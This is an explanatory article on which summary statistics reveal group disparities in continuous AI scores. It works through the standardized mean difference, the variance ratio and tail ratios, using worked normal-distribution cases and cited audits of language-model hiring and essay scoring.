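# Which summary statistics detect group disparities in continuous AI outputs

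## What does it mean for continuous outputs to differ between groups?

Many artificial intelligence systems produce continuous outputs, which are scores, probabilities or ratings on a scale with many values, rather than yes-or-no decisions. A recruitment tool scores job applicants from 0 to 100. A content filter gives the probability that a comment is toxic. A language model acting as a judge grades another model's answers from 1 to 10. Auditors check whether such systems treat groups alike, such as women and men or Black and White applicants. For a yes-or-no system, they can compare the two groups' acceptance rates. Continuous outputs have no single obvious comparison, because two groups can have the same average score but differ among the top scorers or in how widely their scores vary. Auditors therefore have to choose a statistic, and no statistic detects every difference.

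### From a score to a decision

A score becomes a decision when somebody picks a cut-off. Suppose a filter gives a comment a toxicity probability of 0.62. A forum that deletes comments scoring 0.8 or above leaves it up, while a children's site that uses the same filter but deletes at 0.5 takes it down. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) points out that each continuous score induces an infinite set of yes-or-no classifiers, one per threshold. It also notes that the organisation that builds a score often leaves the decision to someone else, and that some scores are used without a cut-off, as when a lender charges riskier borrowers more.

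The choice of cut-off can matter a good deal. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 under names that suggested a gender and a race. Black men averaged 0.303 points below white men with similar résumés, and white women averaged 0.223 points above them. Both gaps look negligible on a 100-point scale. The researchers then supposed that an employer hires everyone who scores 80 or more, about 35% of the sample. Under that rule, black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to be hired than white men, and white women were 1.4 points more likely. The hiring gaps were the same size even though the average gaps were not. Part of the reason is probably that GPT-3.5 mostly gave multiples of five, so a small difference in score affects hiring only where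 many candidates are just below the cut-off.

Real recruitment data show the same dependence. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) analysed 77,460 candidates whom a company had scored from 0 to 100 with ten different models, using 50 as its cut-off. Under one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a mean score that was 89% of the mean for Asian candidates, the top group, and reached the overall median at 85% of the Asian rate. They passed the company's cut-off at only 75% of the Asian rate. American regulators treat a ratio of 80% or lower as a warning sign, so an auditor would have found a warning for this group at the company's cut-off but not in the mean or the median. Black candidates under the same model reached the median at only 72% of the Asian rate, so the median was enough to find a warning for them.

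Model judges often grade answers without a cut-off. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a Gemini model grades 2,880 answers from speech-based language models on a scale of 1 to 5, for helpfulness and three other qualities, and the study compares the grades across six speakers' accents. The grades don't divide the answers into passes and fails, but a developer might later introduce a cut-off by discarding every answer graded below 4.

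A model's yes-or-no answer need not come from a score. For each résumé, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model separately how qualified the candidate is from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and what salary to offer. The hiring answer may not match a fixed cutoff on the rating, so auditing one for group disparities does not establish whether the other has them.

### How to describe a set of scores

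For example, the scores of a group, A, might follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean (average) of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In any normal distribution, about 68% of scores lie within one standard deviation of the mean (40 to 60 for group A) and about 95% lie within two (30 to 70).

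A group's 95th percentile is the score that 95% of its members fall at or below, which is about 66.4 here.

The cumulative distribution curve shows all of this at once. Its height at each score z, written F(z), is the share of the group scoring z or less. Group A's curve is at 0.16 for a score of 40, 0.50 for 50 and 0.84 for 60, and then flattens out towards 1. A cut-off at 60 therefore turns away 84% of the group and passes the remaining 1 − F(60), or 16%. The 95th percentile is the score at which the curve reaches 0.95. A tail is the part of the distribution beyond a stated cut-off at either end. Group A's upper tail above 70 contains 2.3% of its members, so an auditor with a sample of 1,000 members would have about 23 cases there.

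### Parity at every threshold

The strictest sense in which two groups can have the same outputs is that no cut-off separates them. Write S for the score and P(S ≥ z | A) for the share of group A that scores z or more. Parity at every threshold holds when

P(S ≥ z | A) = P(S ≥ z | B) for all z.

Filippi and colleagues state the condition in this form, and Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, call it strong demographic parity. It holds exactly when the two groups' cumulative distribution curves coincide. The groups then also have the same mean, standard deviation, percentiles and tails.

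For yes-or-no outputs, the condition reduces to equal means. If yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, a group's mean is its share of yeses. A cut-off at or below 0 passes everybody, one above 1 passes nobody, and any cut-off in between passes exactly the yeses, so two groups with equal means have equal shares passing at every cut-off. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen language models answer only yes or no to job applications. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones, and because the outputs were yes or no, that number fully describes how the two groups' outputs differ.

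With more than two possible values the argument breaks down. Suppose a judge gives every answer from one group a 5, and gives half of another group's answers a 1 and the other half a 9. Both means are 5. A cut-off at 6 passes none of the first group and half of the second, while a cut-off at 4 passes all of the first and, again, half of the second. For scores between 0 and 100 the general relation is

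mean of A − mean of B = ∫ [P(S ≥ z | A) − P(S ≥ z | B)] dz,

with the integral running over all cut-offs from 0 to 100. The difference in means adds up the gaps at every cut-off and keeps their signs, so an advantage for A at low cut-offs can cancel an advantage for B at high ones. Equal means say only that the sum is zero.

Even so, definitions based on the mean are common. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) reports that most previous work measures demographic disparity as a difference or ratio of means. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) calls a model judge unbiased when its expected score stays the same after a change that leaves an answer's content and logic intact. If the expectation is taken over many answers, a judge that raised half of a group's grades by two points and lowered the other half by two would meet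 this condition. Jiang and colleagues describe equal means as a relaxation of parity, and note that developers often impose them during training because equality of the decisions themselves is hard to optimise.

Comparing groups at a single cut-off can also miss differences between them. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical groups that have equal shares above one decision threshold but visibly different distributions of risk on either side of it.

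### Different people, or the same input with a different name

To obtain the two sets of scores, an auditor can either collect the scores of actual applicants and compare them by group, or score inputs that are identical except for a group marker, usually a name or a pronoun. Labour economists developed the second design, called the correspondence experiment, by sending employers matched résumés under White-sounding and Black-sounding names.

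Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, made both comparisons using the same 801 applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They first had GPT-3.5 rate the real applicants from 1 to 5. At a pass mark of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. At 4, White applicants passed more often, and at 3 the rates were nearly equal. The estimates at the higher pass marks were imprecise, but even precise ones could not have been used to separate bias from real differences between the applicants. So the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, and gave them to eight models. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to versions with women's names and to those with Black, Hispanic or Asian names. GPT-3.5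 did too, so the raw difference at a pass mark of 4 was in the opposite direction from the effect of the name.

The second design answers a narrower question than the first, so it is not simply better. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the gaps between groups hardly changed, and models could still infer race and gender from what was left. A system that ignored names would pass a name-swapping audit but might still give a group lower scores because of its members' colleges, previous jobs or dialect.

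It is also hard to change only the marker. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés and had five models estimate a salary. The male versions received average estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher in every combination of model and recruiter role, but they also carried adjectives such as "decisive" where the female ones had "empathetic". When both versions had the same adjectives, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, in the cases where their effect was detectable. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises results from Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group changed the size and even the direction of the measured bias. Bookkeeping errors can also look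 like a group effect. In one part of their hiring audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found a raw gap of 0.32 against Black names, but the two groups of names had been attached to different applications. The gap shrank to 0.01 when they compared names on the same applications.

Matched inputs also let the auditor compare results within each pair. The 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5-turbo is the net result of 953 pairs in which only the White-named candidate advanced and 443 in which only the Black-named candidate did. Comparing two distributions shows the net difference but not how many pairs favored each group.

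Under either design, the result is a disparity, meaning a difference between groups in the distribution of outputs, whether or not it is unfair. Becker and colleagues write "disparity measure" instead of "fairness measure" because even a large gap may have a justification. Outputs can also be unfair without an overall gap, as in Ghassemi and colleagues' example of a lender that approves half of all men and half of all women but favours men at every level of income. Judging fairness therefore usually also requires comparing people who are equal in whatever the score is supposed to reflect.

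### Three worked cases

Each statistic can be tried on the same three artificial cases. In all three, group A is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, as above, and only group B changes.

In the shift case, B is normal with mean 47 and the same standard deviation of 10, so the whole curve sits three points lower. In the spread case, B has the same mean as A but a standard deviation of 12. Filippi and colleagues use a similar pair, two normal groups centred on 50 with unequal spreads, to argue against statistics that measure only the centre of a distribution. In the upper-tail case, B equals A except that every score above 65 is lowered by 5 points. This might happen if a system rated the two groups alike except for candidates who looked outstanding, whom it underrated in one group.

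| | Mean | Share at 40 or above | Share at 50 or above | Share at 60 or above | Share at 70 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50.0 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| B, shift case | 47.0 | 75.8% | 38.2% | 9.7% | 1.1% |
| B, spread case | 50.0 | 79.8% | 50.0% | 20.2% | 4.8% |
| B, upper-tail case | 49.7 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.6% |

None of the three cases has parity at every threshold. In the shift case, a smaller share of B than of A exceeds each cut-off. In the spread case, B's share is smaller at cut-offs below 50, equal at 50 and larger above it, so which group the system favours depends on the employer's cut-off. In the upper-tail case, the shares are equal at every cut-off up to 60. A gap then opens and is widest at 65, which 6.7% of A and 2.3% of B exceed. Either audit design could have produced any of these distributions, so the distributions alone don't identify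 the cause.

A statistic detects a disparity when it meets two conditions. It must differ from its no-difference value, which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio, and it must do so by more than chance would produce in a sample of realistic size. The difference in means fails the first condition in the spread case, where it is zero however much data the auditor collects. In the upper-tail case it meets the first condition, with a gap of a third of a point, but will usually fail the second, because with 500 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference in means by about 0.6 points. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their audit by planting disparities of known size in its rankings. The audit estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.62. Its estimate for a planted disparity of 0.10 was also close, at 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.07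 to 0.22, so the audit could not rule out zero.

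## What does the standardized mean difference show?

In the shift case, group B's mean is three points below group A's. Whether three points is a lot depends on how widely the scores vary. It would be a large gap if nearly everybody scored between 48 and 52, and a modest one if scores ran from 20 to 80. The standardized mean difference, or d, allows for this by dividing the gap by a standard deviation:

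d = (mean of A − mean of B) / standard deviation.

In the shift case, d is 3/10, so the two means are 0.3 standard deviations apart. A positive d means A scores higher on average, and a negative d means B does. Because d has no units, it stays the same if a developer converts scores from a 0 to 100 scale to a 0 to 10 scale.

### Which standard deviation?

Each group has its own standard deviation, so the auditor has to decide what to divide by. The usual choice is to pool the two:

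s = √{[(n_A − 1)s_A² + (n_B − 1)s_B²] / (n_A + n_B − 2)},

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in the samples and s_A and s_B are the samples' standard deviations. Researchers call the result Cohen's d, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. In small samples it comes out slightly too large on average. The statistician Larry Hedges worked out a correction, and the corrected statistic, Hedges' g, is approximately

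g = d × [1 − 3/(4ν − 1)], with ν = n_A + n_B − 2.

With ten people in each group, a d of 0.30 becomes a g of 0.29. With 500 in each, d and g are equal to three decimal places, so most audits of AI systems don't need the small-sample correction.

The choice of denominator matters much more when the groups' spreads differ. Suppose group A has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, while group B has a mean of 44 and a standard deviation of 20. The gap is six points, but d can range from 0.30, if the auditor divides by group B's standard deviation, to 0.60, if the auditor divides by group A's.

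| Denominator | Size | d |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's standard deviation | 10.0 | 0.60 |
| Group B's standard deviation | 20.0 | 0.30 |
| Pooled, with groups of equal size | 15.8 | 0.38 |
| Total (everybody's scores together), with groups of equal size | 16.1 | 0.37 |
| Geometric mean of the two standard deviations | 14.1 | 0.42 |

The pooled version here depends on how many people the auditor sampled from each group. With 900 people from A and 100 from B, d is 0.53. With 100 from A and 900 from B, it is 0.31, although the system treats both groups as before. Averaging the two variances with equal weights, as Cohen later recommended for unequal spreads, removes this dependence. Hopkins and Rowlands, in *Standardization and other approaches to meta-analyze differences in means*, argue instead for using the standard deviation of a reference or control group. That makes sense in a drug trial,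 where the untreated patients are an obvious reference. The choice is less clear in an audit of men's and women's scores, and in the example above, switching the reference from A to B halves d.

The geometric mean in the last row is a recent proposal. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric standardized mean difference and its application to meta-analysis*, consider the ordinary pooled d meaningless when the variances differ, because there is then no common standard deviation for it to estimate. They add that no exactly unbiased estimator of d may exist if the denominator is an arithmetic average of the two variances. Multiplying powers of the two standard deviations solves that problem, and in their simulations the corrected geometric version had less bias and more reliable confidence intervals than the alternatives, mostly in small samples. When the variances are far apart, they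 advise researchers to choose a definition using knowledge of their subject. That seems right, since which group's spread is relevant can't be determined by a formula. When the standard deviations differ as little as in the spread case (10 and 12), a gap of three points gives a d between 0.25 and 0.30 under any of these definitions.

Researchers who audit by swapping names can also divide the average change in score by the standard deviation of the changes within pairs. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 across résumés, but the changes from swapping names have a standard deviation of only 2, an average change of 0.3 points gives a d of 0.03 with the first denominator and 0.15 with the second. Both are legitimate, but readers can't compare d between audits unless they know which denominator each one used.

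### When is d a complete summary?

If both groups are normal with the same standard deviation, d fully describes how they differ, apart from the units. When scores are measured in standard deviations from group A's mean, group A has a mean of 0, group B has a mean of −d, and both have a standard deviation of 1. These two distributions depend only on d, so any comparison that doesn't depend on the units can be calculated from it.

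The overlap of the two bell curves is the area that lies under both. The curves cross halfway between the means, and the overlap is 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution at or below x. The formulas here assume that A has the higher mean. In the shift case, the curves cross at 48.5 and overlap by 88%.

The probability of superiority is the chance that a random member of A scores above a random member of B, with ties counted as half. The difference between two such scores is normal. Its mean is the difference between the group means, and its variance is the sum of the group variances, so in the shift case it has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.1. The chance that it exceeds zero is Φ(d/√2) in general and Φ(3/14.1) in this case, so A's member would have the higher score about 58% of the time.

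Tail ratios follow too. At a cut-off c standard deviations above A's mean, the share of A beyond it divided by the share of B beyond it is

[1 − Φ(c)] / [1 − Φ(c + d)].

When d is 0.3, this gives 1.3 at a cut-off of 50, 1.6 at 60 and 2.1 at 70. An auditor who knew only d could therefore have calculated the whole shift-case row of the earlier table.

### What happens in the other two cases?

In the spread case the means are equal, so d is 0 whatever its denominator. Yet B's members are about twice as likely as A's to score 70 or above.

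In the upper-tail case, the means are a third of a point apart, so d is about 0.03. B's standard deviation, about 9.4, is slightly smaller than A's, but this hardly affects d. Few people would investigate a difference that small, even though A's members are nearly three times as likely as B's to exceed 65.

Statisticians often suggest the probability of superiority, the chance that a random score from one group exceeds a random score from the other, as a more robust alternative to d. It uses only the order of the scores, so one extremely high score barely changes it, and stretching part of the scale has no effect. But in the spread case it is exactly 0.5, the value for identical groups, because B's extra high scores and extra low scores cancel out. The same happens with any two continuous distributions that are symmetric around the same centre, whatever their shapes. In the upper-tail case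 it is about 0.504, so it is no more useful than d there. Its robustness helps with outliers and odd scales, but not with detecting disparities outside the centre.

### Why do researchers still use d?

The main advantage of d is that it needs little data. About 175 people in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a true d of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, whereas a sample of 175 people from A would contain only about four with scores above 70. Researchers can also calculate d from published means, standard deviations and sample sizes, without the individual scores. The sign of d shows which group scores higher on average.

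The standardized mean difference also lets researchers pool studies that used different scales. Shi and colleagues give the example of two depression questionnaires, one with a maximum of 63 points and another that can exceed 80. Averaging raw gaps from the two would give the longer scale too much influence. The same problem arises in audits of AI systems, where one audit may use scores from 0 to 100 and another may use ratings from 1 to 5.

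However, pooling d across studies can be misleading. Pustejovsky (2021), in *Implications of mean-variance relationships for standardized mean differences*, says that d works best when the studies' scales are related by a simple linear conversion. This is implausible if the spread of the scores depends on their mean. Suppose that a model judge counts errors in answers, that the variance of the counts equals their mean (as in a Poisson distribution), and that one group always gets 20% more errors than the other. On easy questions, the lower group averages 4 errors, so the gap is 0.8, and dividing it by that group's standard deviation of 2 gives a d of 0.4. On hard questions, the lower group averages 25 errors, so the gap is 5, the standard deviation is 5, and d is 1.0. d is therefore 2.5 times as large on the hard questions, even though the relative disadvantage is the same.

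Pustejovsky simulated 60 studies of proportions in which one group's mean was always close to 70% of the other's. Two arbitrary features of the studies, the baseline mean and the number of test items, explained about 92% of the real variation in d between studies. The same could easily happen with toxicity probabilities, since scores that are nearly all close to 0 have little room to vary.

Random noise in the scores causes a similar problem. If a judge's grades vary from run to run, the standard deviation grows and d shrinks. In the shift case, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 to both groups would reduce d from 0.30 to 0.21, though the gap would still be three points.

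### Where do 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 come from?

Cohen proposed calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large in a 1969 book on statistical power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. A researcher has to guess the size of an effect before deciding how many people to recruit, and Cohen offered the three values for researchers with no better basis for a guess. He illustrated them with the heights of American girls, which differ by a d of about 0.2 between ages 15 and 16, about 0.5 between 14 and 18, and about 0.8 between 13 and 18. Cohen thought people could see a medium difference with the naked eye.

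So the benchmarks rest on convention and on a rough idea of what is noticeable. They have no connection with how many people a disparity affects, which depends on the cut-off. For normal groups with equal spread, they correspond to the following:

| d | Overlap | Probability of superiority | Tail ratio at two standard deviations above A's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 (shift case) | 88% | 0.58 | 2.1 |
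| 0.5 | 80% | 0.64 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.71 | 8.9 |

With a "small" d of 0.2, if an employer set the cut-off at A's mean, B would pass at 84% of A's rate, which is above the regulators' 80% warning level. If the cut-off were two standard deviations above A's mean, B would pass at only 61% of A's rate. An auditor who dismissed the disparity because d is small would miss the large gap in pass rates at the higher cut-off.

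### What do the test-scoring flags measure?

Automated test scoring has stricter limits, 0.15 and sometimes 0.10, but they apply to a different quantity. Testing organisations train software to predict the scores that human raters would give to essays and short answers. Before relying on it, they compare the two sets of scores for the same answers:

(mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation.

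The denominator of the standardized mean difference is usually the pooled standard deviation of the machine and human scores. When the statistic is computed within one group of pupils, it shows whether the machine gives that group lower or higher scores than people do. It doesn't show how far that group's scores are from another group's.

The 0.15 limit comes from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), written by researchers at Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) explains that the framework was developed to evaluate e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring program, and that not everyone in the field accepts all of its recommendations. There was a practical reason to check groups separately, as *Understanding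 Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable differences between e-rater's and human raters' mean scores for essays that certain demographic groups wrote for the GRE, a graduate admissions test.

There is little justification for the exact value of 0.15. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) describes such limits as rules of thumb. It justifies a companion limit, a correlation of at least 0.70 between machine and human scores, on the grounds that the machine then accounts for roughly half of the variance. It reports 0.15 as a widely used criterion but gives no similar rationale. It also mentions a limit of 0.10, but that limit applies to how far machine–human agreement may fall below agreement between two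 humans, not to d. *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (Liu, Brew and colleagues, 2014) likewise credits the 0.15 limit to Williamson and colleagues, and calls the choice of limits for one common measure of agreement "rather arbitrary".

In *Machines Imitating Humans*, an article from the education research organisation WestEd, Nesbitt and Quesen give 0.10 as an example of a limit on d itself for each student group. They don't derive it from anything. Differences within these limits can still change pass rates. If a group's scores were normally distributed and a machine scored the group 0.15 standard deviations lower than humans did, the share reaching a pass mark set at the group's average human score would fall from 50% to 44%. With a difference of 0.10, it would fall to 46%.

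The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* shows the 0.15 limit in use. Texas scored about 9.7 million answers to its reading and writing tests using both software and human raters. In a random sample of answers with both kinds of score, the agency checked seven overlapping groups, including girls, boys, Black pupils and pupils learning English. Every question met the limit in every group, and the average differences for each group and type of question were between −0.05 and 0.03. This is good evidence that the software reproduced the human scores on average in each group, but it does not show how large the gaps between the groups were.

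Those gaps can be large even when machine and human scores agree closely. *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers* (2008) compared White and Asian students with all others on open-ended tasks. The two groups' mean scores were about two thirds of a standard deviation apart whether people or software did the scoring, and the software narrowed the gap very slightly, if at all. Nesbitt and Quesen warn that if the human raters are biased, agreement with them cannot show that the machine's scores are valid.

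A machine can also widen the gap between two groups without exceeding the limit in either. Suppose it scores group A 0.15 standard deviations higher than humans do, and group B 0.15 lower. Each group is just within the limit, but if the standard deviations are the same, the gap between A and B has grown by 0.30, which is as large as the whole disparity in the shift case. With a limit of 0.10, the gap could still grow by 0.20.

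Williamson and colleagues intended the comparison of means to be one of several checks. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) lists three others from their framework: whether the association between machine and human scores is equally strong in each group, how reliable the machine's scores are in each group, and how well they predict a second human rating or an outside criterion. According to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), most evaluations make or report only the comparison of means.

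A flag does not prove unfairness either. Madnani and colleagues treat it as a reason to look for the source of the difference, which may be, for example, a skill that human raters consider and the software does not measure.

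## How do differences in spread and shape affect the tails?

A difference in spread, which d can't detect, has little effect near the middle of a distribution but a large effect in the tails. For normally distributed groups, a short derivation shows why, and how the effect compares with that of a difference in means.

### Why spread wins far from the mean

Measure scores in standard deviations from group A's mean, so that A has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Group B has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The height of a bell curve at a score x, called its density, shows how common scores near x are:

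f_A(x) = (1/√(2π)) exp(−x²/2)

f_B(x) = (1/(σ√(2π))) exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²)).

Dividing the second by the first and taking the logarithm gives

ln[f_B(x)/f_A(x)] = ½(1 − 1/σ²)x² + (μ/σ²)x − μ²/(2σ²) − ln σ.

The last two terms don't depend on the score. The middle term comes from the difference in means and grows in proportion to x, while the first term comes from the difference in spread and grows with x². With any nonzero coefficient, however small, the x² term eventually outgrows the x term.

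In the shift case, μ is −0.3 and σ is 1, so the x² term vanishes and the log density ratio of B to A is −0.3x − 0.045. Each standard deviation above the mean multiplies the density ratio of A to B by e^0.3, or 1.35. In the spread case, μ is 0 and σ is 1.2, so the log density ratio of B to A is 0.153x² − 0.182. The density ratio of B to A grows by a factor of 2.1 between two and three standard deviations above the mean, and by a factor of 2.9 between three and four.

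The share of a group beyond a cut-off is the area under its curve from there on, so tail ratios follow the same pattern:

| Cut-off | Shift case: A's share ÷ B's share | Spread case: B's share ÷ A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 70 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 90 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

At a cut-off of 70, the two disparities are equally large but favour opposite groups. In the shift case, B is over-represented among scores below 30 and under-represented among scores above 70. In the spread case, B is over-represented in both ranges.

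Hill and Fox (2022), in *Extreme Tail Ratios and Overrepresentation among Subpopulations with Normal Distributions*, prove that if two normal groups have different variances, the one with the larger variance dominates both tails, whatever the means are. Its tail ratio grows without limit farther into the tails. In their example, one group has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other has a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 11. The proportion of the second group scoring above 130 is 3.1 times that of the first, so if the groups are the same size, more than three quarters of the people above that score belong to the second.

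The cut-off above which B has the larger share can be very high, though. Suppose A has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, while B has a mean of 47 and a standard deviation of 12. Equal shares of the two groups lie above a cut-off of −μ/(σ − 1) standard deviations from A's mean, which is 1.5 here, or a score of 65. An employer would therefore pass a larger share of A with a cut-off of 60, but a larger share of B with a cut-off of 70. If B's standard deviation were 10.5 instead, the shares would be equal at six standard deviations above A's mean, a score of 110, which is off the scale. The theorem would still hold, but no usable cut-off would favour B.

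### Small differences in mean and spread together

When the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, both differences increase its share of the highest scores. In *Sex Differences in Mental Test Scores, Variability, and Numbers of High-Scoring Individuals* (1995), Hedges and Nowell give an example in which boys' mean is 0.3 standard deviations above girls' and boys' variance is 15% larger. By their account, there could then be 2.5 times as many boys as girls in the top 5% of scorers and more than six times as many in the top 0.1%.

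The figures are right, give or take rounding. For two normal groups of equal size, the ratios come out as follows:

| Boys per girl | Top 5% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means only (d = 0.3) | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Difference in variance only (15%) | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Both | 2.4 | 6.2 |

The combined ratio is close to the product of the separate ratios, because the terms add on the logarithmic scale. A 15% difference in variance has only a small effect in the top 5%, but in the top 0.1% it more than doubles the imbalance that the means alone would produce.

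These results depend on the shape of the curves, and Hill and Fox show that they fail for some other symmetric distributions. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails. If one Cauchy group is twice as spread out as another, the tail ratio levels off at 2 instead of continuing to grow. The Laplace distribution falls away exponentially on both sides of its median. If two Laplace groups are equally spread and their medians differ by one unit of scale, the tail ratio stays at about 2.7 however high the cut-off is. AI scores are often further from normal than either distribution, since many have a fixed maximum and some cluster on round numbers, as GPT-3.5's résumé scores did. An auditor can therefore use the normal formulas to see what a difference in spread might do, but shouldn't report a tail ratio calculated from means and standard deviations as if it came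 from counting the people in the tail.

### The variance ratio

The usual statistic for comparing spread is the variance ratio, one group's variance divided by the other's:

VR = s_B² / s_A².

The variance ratio is 1 in the shift case and 1.44 in the spread case, where the standard deviations are 12 and 10. Some authors divide the standard deviations instead, which would give 1.2, so it helps to check which ratio a study uses.

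Researchers often use the logarithm of the variance ratio, lnVR, because the plain ratio isn't symmetric. Swapping the groups in the spread case turns 1.44 into 0.69, which looks closer to 1, while lnVR only changes sign, from 0.36 to −0.36. For normal scores, lnVR also has a simple standard error, approximately √[2/(n_A − 1) + 2/(n_B − 1)]. With 500 people in each group, the 95% interval for the variance ratio in the spread case is about 1.21 to 1.72, so the ratio easily detects the difference in spread that d can't. About 240 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

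In the upper-tail case the ratio is 0.89, because lowering B's best scores brings them closer to the rest of the group's scores. This signal is also real, but it is weak. With 500 people per group, the interval would run from 0.74 to 1.06, and an 80% chance of detecting the signal would require about 2,000 people per group.

### Dividing spread by the mean

A variance ratio can reflect the means as much as the spread. For incomes, response times or error counts, groups with higher averages tend to have larger variances too. The coefficient of variation, or CV, allows for this by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, and lnCVR is the logarithm of one group's CV divided by the other's. Dwyer, in *Recovering Parametric Inference for Skewed, Small-Sample, and Heteroscedastic Data*, writes the relationship as

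VR = (ratio of CVs)² × (ratio of means)².

Dwyer's example compares bilirubin, a substance in the blood, between patients and a control group. The standard deviation is 3.4 for patients and 0.5 for controls, so the variance ratio is 46. The patients' mean is about three times as high, which accounts for a factor of 9, and their larger coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) accounts for the remaining factor of about 5. If the data are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the variance ratio of the logarithms is only 2.6.

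The CV makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, which a 1-to-5 rating lacks. If a group's ratings have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the CV is 0.25, but relabeling the same ratings 0 to 4 raises it to 0.33. In the shift case, lnCVR is 0.06 even though the two groups have the same spread, because B's mean is lower. lnVR is safer for most scores and ratings from AI systems.

### Testing whether variances differ

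The classical test compares the variance ratio with the F distribution, which describes how the ratio varies from sample to sample if the true variances are equal and both groups are normal. The second condition matters much more here than it does for tests of means. How precisely a sample variance estimates the true one depends on the distribution's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. In a large sample of n scores,

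variance of s² ≈ σ⁴(κ − 1)/n,

where κ is the kurtosis. It is 3 for a normal distribution, and the F test takes that value for granted.

For a Laplace distribution, κ is 6, so the true standard error is √(5/2), or about 1.6, times what the F test assumes. This raises the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 21%. For scores spread evenly across a range, κ is 1.8 and the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.2%, but the test also misses many real differences. Collecting more data doesn't correct these error rates, because the true and assumed standard errors shrink in proportion. The F test would raise too many false alarms on toxicity probabilities, since most are near 0 and a few are near 1.

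Levene-type tests avoid the problem by replacing each score with its absolute distance from the centre of its own group, then comparing the groups' average distances with an ordinary test of means. In the spread case, A's members are 8.0 points from the centre on average and B's are 9.6. The test estimates from the data how much the distances vary, instead of assuming a normal shape, so in large samples it stays close to its stated error rate. Levene's original version measured distance from the mean. A later version by Brown and Forsythe uses the median, which works better for skewed scores. For normal scores with the spread case's difference, the test needs only slightly more people, about 270 per group instead of 240.

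Unequal spread can also distort tests of the means. Dwyer notes that the ordinary t-test, which pools the two variances, gives too many false alarms when the smaller group is more variable and too few when the larger group is more variable. In an audit of real applicants, minority groups are usually the smaller sample, so auditors should use Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume equal variances.

### What the variance ratio misses

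A variance ratio of 1.44 means that B's scores are more spread out, which helps B at high cut-offs and hurts it at low ones. Readers therefore can't tell from the ratio which group benefits.

The variance ratio also can't show which tail differs, because squaring deviations from the mean treats high and low scores alike. In the upper-tail case, the system underrates B's best candidates and the ratio is 0.89. The mirror-image system, which overrates B's worst candidates by raising every B score below 35 by 5 points and leaving the rest unchanged, gives the same ratio.

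Differences in shape can leave the ratio at exactly 1. Suppose that nobody in B scores below 40, and that B's scores above 40 follow an exponential distribution, which is most crowded at the bottom and thins out steadily, with an average of 10 points above the minimum. B's mean is then 50 and its standard deviation is 10, the same as A's, so d is 0 and the variance ratio is 1. But the groups are very different:

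| Share at or above | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Skewed group B | 100% | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.0% | 1.8% |

An auditor who reported only means and variances would find no difference between the groups here, although members of B are nearly 14 times as likely as members of A to reach 80.

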